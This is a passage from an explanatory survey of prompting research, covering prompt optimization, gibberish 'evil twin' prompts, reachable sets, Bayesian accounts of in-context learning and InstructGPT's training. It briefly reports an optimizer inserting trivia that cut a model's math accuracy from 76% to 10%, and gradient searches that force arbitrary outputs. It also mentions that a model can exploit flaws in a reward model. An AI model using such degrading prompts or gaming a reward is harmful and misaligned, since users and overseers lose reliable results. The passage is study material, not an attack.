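The gains were uneven. On the two-search questions, GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 38 to 69. One instruction in the final prompt for the second query was to name the wider region if the first document gave the population of a parish but the question concerned the region. IFBench is the test closest to the control of text, because it measures how well a model follows instructions. On it, the same model rose only from 47.8 to 52.7, and Qwen3 8B from 36.9 to 38.6. The starting prompts were also minimal, so the averages don't show how GEPA compares with a careful human writer.

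The same search can also find prompts that make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA look for wording that would lower accuracy without changing the task, and it inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into a short instruction. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition math fell from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its response by copying the placeholder from the instruction instead of replacing it with an answer.

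Work on optimizers continues, and *APEX* (2026) adds dynamic selection of the data that guides the search. The retests of 2025 and 2026 address whether optimized prompts still help on newer models.

### Prompts that work but make no sense

GEPA's prompts read like ordinary instructions, but gradient search can produce gibberish that works about as well. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for such gibberish on purpose. They took an ordinary prompt p*, had a model write 100 texts from it, and looked for another prompt p that made the same texts as probable as possible. This amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

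KL(p* ‖ p) = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

where d is a text the model writes after p*. The value is zero if both prompts give every text the same probability. The search itself swaps tokens by gradient, much as AutoPrompt does.

For "Describe the star formation process.", the search found a string that starts with "Produ bundcules" and ends with "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4 from the original. A low divergence means that the model is about as likely to write the same texts, word for word, from either prompt. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the 100 texts, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, its result was closer to the original than the guess was in 92% of cases. This doesn't make gibberish the better prompt, because GPT-4's question might lead to an equally good explanation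 in a different style.

The strings also worked on models that were not used in the search. Melamed and colleagues gave other models 100 strings found with the open model Vicuna and had GPT-4 rate whether the responses answered the original prompts. Gemini Pro's responses received the top rating for 75 of the strings, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied what made such strings work. They collected 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made the base model Pythia-6.9B write exactly the same short continuation as it did when prompted with a passage from Wikipedia. Then they deleted, replaced and shuffled the tokens.

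In 73% of the prompts, at least one token could be deleted without changing the continuation. Such tokens are probably there only because the search had to fill ten positions. The last token could almost never be deleted. It usually formed a natural word sequence with the start of the continuation, even when the rest of the prompt was garbled.

Next the team replaced the remaining tokens one at a time, trying 10,000 common tokens in each position. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some were fillers, which hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Occasionally a swap changed the output in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled prompt changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city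 in Canada".

Melamed and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite, that garbled prompts depend on nearly all their tokens, more so than ordinary prompts. But they tested each token by replacing it with the same placeholder for unknown text. A filler token that could be swapped for many ordinary words may still break the prompt when swapped for that placeholder.

Shuffling the tokens in the garbled prompts almost eliminated their effect. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the original continuation, shuffled prompts scored 0.03, or 0.06 if the last token stayed in place. The garbled prompts were therefore more than loose collections of keywords. Melamed and colleagues measured changes in probability instead and found that sensitivity to order varied by model family. Garbled prompts were less sensitive to order than ordinary ones for Pythia, but more sensitive for Mistral.

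Ordinary text behaved in much the same way. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages, and Pythia still wrote the same continuation. The shortened passages were often no longer grammatical. A prompt's meaning therefore matters, but mostly through individual words and short sequences, and full sentences are often unnecessary. On the Bayesian account, a few telling words may be enough evidence. The model only had to reproduce a continuation of about eight tokens in these tests, so they don't show that a garbled prompt could replace detailed instructions for a long text.

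### Reachable sets

Optimization finds a good prompt for a given goal, but a failed search leaves open whether a suitable prompt exists. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, approached this question with control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how far an input can move a system toward a desired state. The system here is a language model with some fixed text x₀ in its context. The input is a prompt u of at most k tokens, placed before x₀. The reachable set contains every output that some such prompt can produce:

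Rₖ(x₀) = { y : there is a prompt u with at most k tokens after which the model continues u + x₀ with y }

The definition assumes that the model always picks the most probable token, so that the output depends only on the context. In the bank example from the first section, "willing" would belong to the reachable set of "and the bank was", because a mention of a loan makes it the most probable next word.

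Bhargava and colleagues tried to control a single output token in three models with 7 to 40 billion weights. The fixed texts were Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens. For each target token, their software tried prompts of one to three tokens, then used gradient-guided swaps to build prompts of up to ten. It could force the passage's actual next token more than 97% of the time, and any of the model's 75 most probable next tokens at least 85% of the time.

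For targets drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, the search found a working prompt 46% of the time with the model Falcon-7b. Some of the least probable tokens became the most probable after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. These percentages are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt would work.

To prove that some outputs are out of reach, the team derived a mathematical condition for a single attention layer, whose output is a weighted mixture of contributions from the prompt and from x₀. The contribution of x₀ has two parts, one pointing toward the desired output and one at right angles to it. The prompt has to cancel the second part. If the length of that part at any position exceeds k × γ, where γ depends on the layer's weights and on x₀, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. The limit grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts can cancel more. The proof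 doesn't extend to a full model, which stacks many such layers with other operations between them.

### From one token to a whole text

Forcing a model to write one particular token is much easier than forcing it to write a particular text. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, or 2¹⁶, which allows about 2¹⁶⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens and 2¹⁶⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens. If the model always picks the most probable next token, each prompt produces exactly one text. Prompts of ten tokens can therefore reach at most one in 2¹⁴⁴⁰ of those texts.

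Few users need one exact text. They want any text that has the target attribute, and there are usually many. But they also want one prompt that works for many inputs, and reliable control requires one that works for nearly all of them, even when the software draws tokens at random. A reachable set shows only that for each passage and target, some prompt works. That prompt may be different every time, and it may be gibberish. The forced token affects what follows, but later words can still lead the text elsewhere.

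Theoretical work on meaning has a similar problem with probability. According to *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), Soatto and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under idealized assumptions, a prompt can lead a model to any meaning. In practice, the probability of this may be negligible. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research, which now covers changes to weights and activations as well as prompts.

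In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) present the closest formal study of whole texts. They call an outcome controllable if a user can reach it from nearly every starting point, for example from 90% of conversation openings. They also check calibration, which is whether the model delivers the amount of an attribute that the user requests.

The method treats the model as a black box and samples its outputs. An outcome with probability p fails to appear in m samples with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. If the possible scores are divided into N bins, the chance of missing any bin with probability at least p is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With 10 bins and p = 0.05, 104 samples bring this below 5%. If a bin is still empty after that, we can be 95% confident that the tested prompts reach it less than 5% of the time. This guarantee holds only for the kinds of prompts and openings tested.

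Cheng and colleagues asked three instruction-tuned models with 3 or 4 billion weights for stories at target levels of formality between 0 and 1. A classifier scored each story, and the next message gave the score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could cover the whole range within five turns, and all leaned toward formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The feedback often made the models overshoot, so a story that had been too formal became too informal.

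Across versions of Qwen from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the range of formality that users could reach grew with model size, but calibration improved little beyond 4 billion. Without examples, the 14-billion version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Calibration also depended on the attribute. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for a string of one to ten characters, but poorly calibrated when asked for a degree of formality.

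## 2021–2022: what a prompt tells the model

Searching for prompts shows which ones work but not why. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers left open whether the examples in a prompt taught GPT-3 new tasks. Over the next few years, researchers proposed that a prompt picks out a task the model already knows, or that it gives evidence about the kind of document or its writer. Experiments with irrelevant instructions and wrong examples cast doubt on the idea that models read prompts as people do.

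### Locating a task

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argued that the examples in a prompt often teach GPT-3 nothing. A handful of sentence pairs can't convey the vocabulary and grammar of French, so a model that translates well after reading them must have learned French in training. The examples only indicate which of its abilities to use, and in what format. Reynolds and McDonell called this task location. If they were right, a prompt without examples should work just as well, provided it identifies the task clearly.

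They tested this on French-to-English translation with two sizes of GPT-3. Their "simple colon" prompt puts "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" after it. Another prompt describes a "masterful French translator" who translates the phrase flawlessly. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one.

| Prompt | Examples | Smaller model | Larger model |
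|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With the colon prompt, ten examples barely improved the translations, and a single example made them worse. The model seemed to treat the single example as the start of a story and carry its content into the translation. When OpenAI's format failed without examples, the model had often written another French sentence, or a row of blanks as if for a student to fill in, instead of attempting a translation.

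On this view, a good prompt has to rule out continuations the user doesn't want. "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence leaves room for a second French sentence, because the passage to be translated might be longer. Reynolds and McDonell also suggested using familiar characters and situations as shorthand. For example, a conversation between a teacher and a student implies thoroughness and the correction of mistakes more reliably than a direct request for them, which might produce a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong.

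The evidence for task location was limited because it came from one language pair. OpenAI had also reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, higher than any in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test. Translation was also a favorable test of the idea, because GPT-3 had certainly seen French in training.

### Inferring the kind of document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave a similar idea a mathematical form. A model trained on many kinds of document predicts better if it can work out which kind it is continuing. Let k stand for the kind of document. The probability of the next text is the sum of its joint probabilities with every k, and the product rule splits each of these in two:

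p(next text | prompt) = Σₖ p(next text, k | prompt) = Σₖ p(next text | k, prompt) p(k | prompt)

The symbol Σₖ means "add up over all k". Each kind of document makes its own prediction, and the model averages them, weighting each by how probable that kind is after the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

p(k | prompt) = p(prompt | k) p(k) / Σⱼ p(prompt | j) p(j)

The prior, p(k), is the probability that a document is of kind k before taking the prompt into account. The likelihood, p(prompt | k), is the probability of the prompt's words in a document of that kind. The posterior, p(k | prompt), is the probability that the document is of kind k given the prompt.

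Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two kinds of document and the prompt is "Once upon a time".

| | News | Fairy tale |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.00008 | 0.01 |
| Posterior | 0.008 | 0.992 |

Four words are enough to raise the probability that the text is a fairy tale from 0.2 to about 0.99. If "there" comes next with a probability of 0.6 in fairy tales and 0.05 in news, the model gives it a probability of 0.992 × 0.6 + 0.008 × 0.05, or about 0.596, which is almost the same as in fairy tales alone.

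The effect of further cues is easier to follow in odds. Dividing Bayes' rule for fairy tales by Bayes' rule for news cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a fairy tale are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and the phrase is 500 times as likely in a fairy tale. In natural logarithms, −1.4 + 6.2 = 4.8, which corresponds to odds of 125 to 1. If the prompt then mentions a dragon, and dragons are 20 times as likely in fairy tales, this adds 3.0 and raises the odds to 2,500 to 1. If the prompt continues instead with "the minister told reporters", which is 1,000 times as likely in news, this subtracts 6.9 from the 4.8 and lowers the probability of a fairy tale to 0.11. Each likelihood depends on the earlier words, so a cue that repeats what they have already made clear adds little.

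The same sum shows why a weak prompt does little against a strong prior. If only one document in 1,000 were a fairy tale, the log prior odds would be −6.9, and "Once upon a time" would raise the probability of a fairy tale only to 0.33. A vaguer opening that is three times as likely in fairy tales would raise the probability to 0.003. By this reasoning, a prompt for a style that is rare in training needs very distinctive wording or many cues.

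Few-shot prompts pose a problem for this account, because they don't look like any real document. Xie and colleagues used the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The prompt points to a biography, where a nationality often follows a name. But a real biography would go on to Einstein's occupation, so the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable in any kind of document.

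Xie and colleagues proved that the right kind can still become the most probable. After n examples, the likelihood of a wrong kind relative to the right one is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r is −0.5, ten examples reduce the wrong kind's relative weight to e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of what the priors alone would give it. The proof requires each example to provide more information about the right kind than is lost to the unnatural jumps between examples. Longer examples help, and the questions count as evidence along with the answers.

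The proof also assumes that training documents come from hidden Markov models, simple random processes whose output is far less varied than human writing. It assumes that the language model has learned their probabilities exactly and that the training documents included the kind the prompt calls for.

### Inferring or playing a writer

The variable k can also stand for a writer. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote the context, and that these inferences shape what it writes. When a prompt described Pat, a physicist, watching a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum, GPT-3 had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate, but it had Pat predict that the ball would land first when the prompt described Pat as never having seen the demonstration.

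Andreas demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels. The encyclopedia contradicts itself, but each article has a single author, so identifying the author's type helps predict the rest of the article. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, 89% of its output was type A.

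For evidence from real models, Andreas used TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer online is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were true. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. None of the prompts contained the answers, so the model must have encoded many true answers that it didn't give by default. Even with the professor prompt, 42% of the answers were wrong. Andreas concluded that models capture only narrow slices of a writer's beliefs and goals.

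Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, described a chat system as playing a character. The opening of the prompt works like the start of a script, which the model continues in character. They preferred to think of the model as playing many possible characters at once, with each new line of dialogue narrowing the range.

They illustrated this with the game of 20 questions, in which a person asks the model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

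This is the Bayesian picture with characters in place of kinds of document. Shanahan and colleagues took no position on whether the network represents the characters internally, whereas Andreas did, which makes his version easier to test. The role-play view also explains how a conversation can lead a model away from its assigned character, since later dialogue can outweigh a brief description at the start. Shanahan and colleagues mainly discussed base models, and developers have since trained chat models to keep to one character.

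### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Many researchers assumed that a written instruction helps a model as it helps a person, by explaining the task. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested this assumption on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates to go with the two sentences. Some described the task properly, as in "Are we justified in saying that". Misleading templates asked for something else, such as whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates inserted an unrelated remark, such as that fish stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds.

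With between 4 and 256 training examples, models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. GPT-3, which received 16 examples in its prompt, did about equally well with proper, irrelevant and misleading templates. Templates with no added text did much worse. The researchers used the examples to update the weights of most of the other models. Those models could learn the task from the answers regardless of the template, so these results are weaker evidence about ordinary prompting.

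The tests without examples avoid this problem. T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights, scored 78% both with a template containing "Are we justified in saying" and with one containing "Is that grammatically correct?" It would have scored 52.7% on the second if it had been judging grammar. On average, T0++ did score significantly higher with proper instructions than with each of the other kinds of template, so the wording did affect its answers.

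The words allowed as answers mattered more than the instruction. With 32 examples, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of one small model by 22.2 points. Models also learned faster from a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a proper question answered with "cat" or "dog".

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with useless instructions. They tested this assumption in Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They collected 597 responses online, giving each person one test item followed by control questions. They chose easy sentence pairs, and for the misleading instructions they used pairs where the instruction and the inference task required opposite answers. The table gives accuracy on the inference task for two of the instructions.

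| Instruction | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A remark about Middle English grammar | 79% | 83% | 83% | 67% | 75% |
| "Does that have the same meaning as" | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The first row weakens part of the original argument. Webson and Pavlick had found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% after reading the remark about Middle English, but people scored 79%. With no usable instruction, people also guess that the question is whether the second sentence follows from the first. The second row supports the original argument, because people followed the misleading instruction and the models tended not to. GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern across all the misleading instructions, although its results varied widely between them.

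On the Bayesian account, a remark about fish stock is about equally likely whatever the task, so it doesn't change the odds of any task. The model then identifies the task from the two sentences and the choice of "yes" or "no". Misleading instructions are harder to explain this way, because they should be strong evidence for a different task, which only a stronger prior for the inference task would outweigh.

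### Wrong labels in the examples

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, asked whether the answers in a few-shot prompt have to be right. They replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, so a sentence from a glowing review might be labeled "negative". They tested six models, ranging from a version of GPT-2 to GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. Each model made its predictions in two ways.

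Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, examples were better than none. On multiple-choice questions, the two models in this test kept 97% and 100% of the benefit of correct examples. In the worst case, a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points.

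Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels in the usual way. Removing the pairing of text and label eliminated most or all of the examples' benefit. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show what the inputs look like, which answers are possible, and how to format both. They saw this as support for task location, but disagreed with Reynolds and McDonell that examples are therefore unnecessary. They considered examples the clearest way to indicate a task.

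Within months, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reexamined the experiments and found that the labels did affect performance in some settings. Min and colleagues acknowledged that reversing the labels, instead of randomizing them, could substantially lower classification accuracy.

Log-odds can explain the difference between random and reversed labels. Suppose the two candidate tasks are ordinary sentiment labeling and labeling with the meanings reversed. Each correct label adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the ordinary task, and each wrong label subtracts the same amount. Random labels in a two-way task roughly cancel out, so the model relies on its prior, which strongly favors the ordinary task. Consistently reversed labels all count toward the reversed task, and with enough of them the model should switch to it.

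Some larger models do follow reversed labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels in the examples but scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%. Small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings, while large ones scored below chance, which means they had picked up the reversal. GPT-3 fell only to chance. Min and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't hold for all models, and neither does the strongest form of task location, in which examples never teach a new rule. A defender of task location could reply that the larger models had already learned the task of reversing labels.

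Training also affects how easily examples override labels' usual meanings. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction tuning had weakened models' ability to follow reversed labels, and further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it.

Small models still do poorly with reversed labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their answers matched the reversed labels 51.6% of the time on one set of movie reviews and 52.6% on another, about the same as guessing. The paper also emphasizes a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this figure is uninformative. It counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible when every label is reversed.

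### Testing the Bayesian account

Because this account can explain both random and reversed labels after the fact, it has to be tested on predictions that could fail. Xie and colleagues ran the first tests on artificial text. They generated about 10 million tokens from five kinds of document, trained small models on them, and gave the models prompts with up to 64 examples. As predicted, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. More examples did not help models trained on only one kind of document or models tested on a kind they had never seen.

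The theory did not cover some other results. Larger networks used the examples better even when they were no better at predicting ordinary text. A 16-layer model was 85% accurate, compared with 81% for a 12-layer model. Reordering four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the account on a real chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also brought in activation steering. In their theory, examples in the prompt supply evidence, and steering changes the prior. Both should therefore add to the same log-odds:

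log-odds of the target behavior = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ + am

Here b is the log prior odds, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of steering. The constants γ and a set how much the examples and the steering count. The exponent 1 − α is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. If the examples were independent evidence, each would add the same amount. The team included the discount because earlier measurements on language models had shown one.

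In an invented case with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds without steering are −6 + √N. Steering that adds am = 2 raises them to −4 + √N.

| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The probability stays low at first, climbs quickly, then levels off. Steering doesn't change the shape of the curve when it is plotted against √N, but the probability reaches 50% after 16 examples instead of 36.

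The main experiments used five personas that the model rarely adopts, including a psychopathic one and a narcissistic one. Each example asked whether the model would make a statement such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want", and gave the answer that fit the persona. Prompts contained up to 128 examples. The theory predicted that the model's behavior would follow an S-shaped curve as the number of examples increased, and another as steering got stronger, and that the two effects would add in log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues found all three. They fitted the constants on some steering strengths and predicted the model's behavior at others. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities, and a correlation of 0.97 with the number of examples needed to reach even odds.

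These tests support the additive form more than the explanation behind it. The team estimated b from the model's behavior instead of measuring the prior separately, so the fit can't show that b reflects how common such text was in training. The formula describes choices between two behaviors, averaged over many prompts. It fails when steering is very strong, and in one other model steering had no clear effect. Real attributes also overlap. In *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks concepts inside a model as a story unfolds, steering toward sadness also changed how strongly the model registered anger.

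A stricter test is whether a model's successive predictions are consistent with each other. Suppose a model has seen a series of coin flips whose order carries no information, and it gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the next flip. A Bayesian learner's probability of heads on the flip after that, averaged over the possible results of the next one, must also be 0.7. This is called the martingale property. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), one 2024 study found that language models violate this property and concluded that they do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way, while another from the same year judged their behavior consistent with Bayesian learning. Bigelow and colleagues' formula could hold approximately even if models violate the martingale property.

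### Rules and evidence inside the network

The Bayesian account describes what a model writes without saying how the network arrives at it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, examined how two parts of a prompt affect the next token: rules, which set how to respond, and evidence, which supplies the facts. They compared prompts that were identical except for what the rule or the evidence stated. For a fixed response y, the effect of the original prompt C relative to the altered prompt C′ is

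Φ(y) = log p(y | C) − log p(y | C′)

which is also the sum of the changes in log-probability at each token of y. The team then subtracted the Φ of a response that broke the rule or contradicted the evidence from the Φ of one that complied. The result is the change in log-odds between the two responses, the same kind of quantity as in the fairy-tale example. In three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it usually favored the compliant response.

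To test whether the models relied on these parts of the prompt as they wrote, Chen and colleagues removed the information that attention drew from them. Without the rule's contribution, the share of responses in the required format fell from 100% to under 5%. Only 10% to 17% of previously correct facts stayed correct without the evidence's contribution.

A model can also represent a rule or a fact internally and still not act on it. A simple classifier could identify from the network's activations whether a sentence was serving as a rule, as evidence or as a distraction, but this didn't guarantee that the sentence would determine the output. These results suggest that the probability of a behavior can differ from the probability the model assigns to the matching concept, although Bigelow and colleagues had assumed the two were equal.

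Whether the prompt gets the model to choose the right token depends on how far that token trails its strongest rival. Chen and colleagues looked at points where the models had chosen the wrong token, and added the contribution of the rule or evidence again at higher strengths. The table shows how far behind the right token was beforehand and how often the model chose it afterward.

| Failed choice | Gap in log-probability | Rival's advantage | Corrected at 2× | Corrected at 16× |
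|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in a test task | 3.0 | 20 times | 43.7% | 38.8% |
| Fact in a real hallucination | 5.4 | 220 times | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Rule | 14.6 | 2 million times | 0% | 0% |

Adding a random vector of the same size corrected at most 6.2% of the choices for the real hallucinations, so the content of the evidence mattered. The failed rules still failed at 16 times the normal strength, which narrowed their gap only from 14.6 to 11.7.

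## 2022–2025: models are trained to follow prompts

When a rule in the prompt has too little effect, developers can change the model's weights to make it more likely to follow rules. From 2022 they did this on a large scale, so users no longer had to write the opening of a document whose natural continuation was the text they wanted.

### An assistant made from a prompt

An intermediate step was to give a base model a very long prompt. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and an AI assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. They put these conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before each new question, and the base model continued the text with an answer in the same manner. Each turn began with a speaker label, so the software treated the answer as finished when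 the model wrote the human's label.

Two of the researchers had written the conversations without much care, before any tests existed. The assistant never refused a dangerous request in these conversations, but the models often avoided harmful behavior anyway, as one would expect from the role-play view.

The team tested models with 13 million to 52 billion weights on about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. They scored an answer a to a question q by

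log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

which is how much more probable the question makes the answer. Dividing by P(a) keeps a model from preferring an answer merely because it is short or common. The prompt improved the choices, and it helped large models more than small ones. It also reversed a trend in toxicity, measured on 1,000 of the sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues had collected. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. With it, toxicity fell as the models grew.

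Small models wrote worse computer code with the prompt, while the two largest models wrote better code. The prompt's length also seemed to matter, since people who compared the models' answers liked them less when the prompt contained one conversation instead of 14.

### Training the prompt into the weights

A prompt of 4,600 words takes up more than half of a context window of 8,192 tokens, and the model has to process it for every answer. Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations avoids this, but it has a different effect from prompting. Askell and colleagues give the example of a model that has the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt and predicts that 64 comes next. Fine-tuning on the same numbers teaches the model to predict texts that look like lists of numbers, but not to begin them with 64.

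Their solution, context distillation, trains a copy of the model to write without the prompt as the original writes with it. If C is the prompt, X a text, p₀ the original model and p_θ the copy with adjustable weights θ, the loss is

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Context distillation minimizes this difference, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, by changing the weights, while Melamed and colleagues later minimized it by changing the prompt. The training texts come from a large general collection, so the copy learns how the prompt shifts predictions on all kinds of text and doesn't memorize the conversations.

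Suppose a question can be followed only by an answer or by another question. In this invented example, the original model with the prompt gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Before training, its copy without the prompt gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. If training moves the copy's probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15, the loss falls to about 0.01.

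The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests, including toxicity. In direct comparisons, people preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation makes the model slightly worse. Askell and colleagues expected prompting itself to reach a limit. For example, a model that imitates a helpful assistant may wrongly imply that it can book a flight, because a helpful assistant in its training data could.

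### InstructGPT

Other researchers were already training models directly on instructions. They took public datasets of language tasks, put a written instruction before each example and fine-tuned a model on the result. Two well-known examples are FLAN and T0. The T0 family includes T0++, the model that Webson and Pavlick tested. This training consistently improved models' performance on tasks they had not been trained on.

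These tasks differed from what customers wanted. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted the prompts that users had sent to OpenAI's models. About 46% asked for open-ended writing, 11% for brainstorming, and fewer than 4% for classification. The team therefore built its training data around such requests and hired about 40 contractors to show the model what a good response looked like. The team named the resulting models InstructGPT.

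The contractors had to write the earliest prompts themselves, because people rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Later prompts came from users of a trial version. The training then had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote responses to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several responses from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.
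3. The fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to raise the reward model's scores.

Ranking is efficient because a contractor who orders nine responses has settled 36 pairwise comparisons. For each pair, the reward model's loss, as Ouyang and colleagues define it, is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred response, y₂ the other one and r the reward. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in rewards into the probability that a contractor prefers y₁. If the rewards are 2 and 1, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the rewards the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes them apart in the right direction.

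In the reinforcement learning step, raising the reward alone would lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. The training therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the model p₁ that came out of the first step. In simplified form, it maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / p₁(y | x)]

where p is the model in training and β sets the size of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to p₁(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). This has the same form as the rule behind PPLM, except that training builds the score into the weights once.

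In a made-up example, a user writes "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". The model at first gives a probability of 0.2 to a list of ideas and 0.8 to a few more requests of the same sort, as on a worksheet. If the list's reward is 1 higher and β is 0.5, its odds are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, from 0.25 to 1.85, and its probability rises to 0.65.

Contractors then compared responses to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, which has the same number of weights, 85% of the time. When GPT-3 received a few-shot prompt designed to make it follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT's responses 71% of the time, so a good prompt provided only part of the benefit of training. They even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of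 the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Training data also mattered. The team fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, then compared these models and InstructGPT with the model from the first step of their own procedure. Contractors preferred the FLAN version to that model 30% of the time, the T0 version 27%, and InstructGPT 73%.

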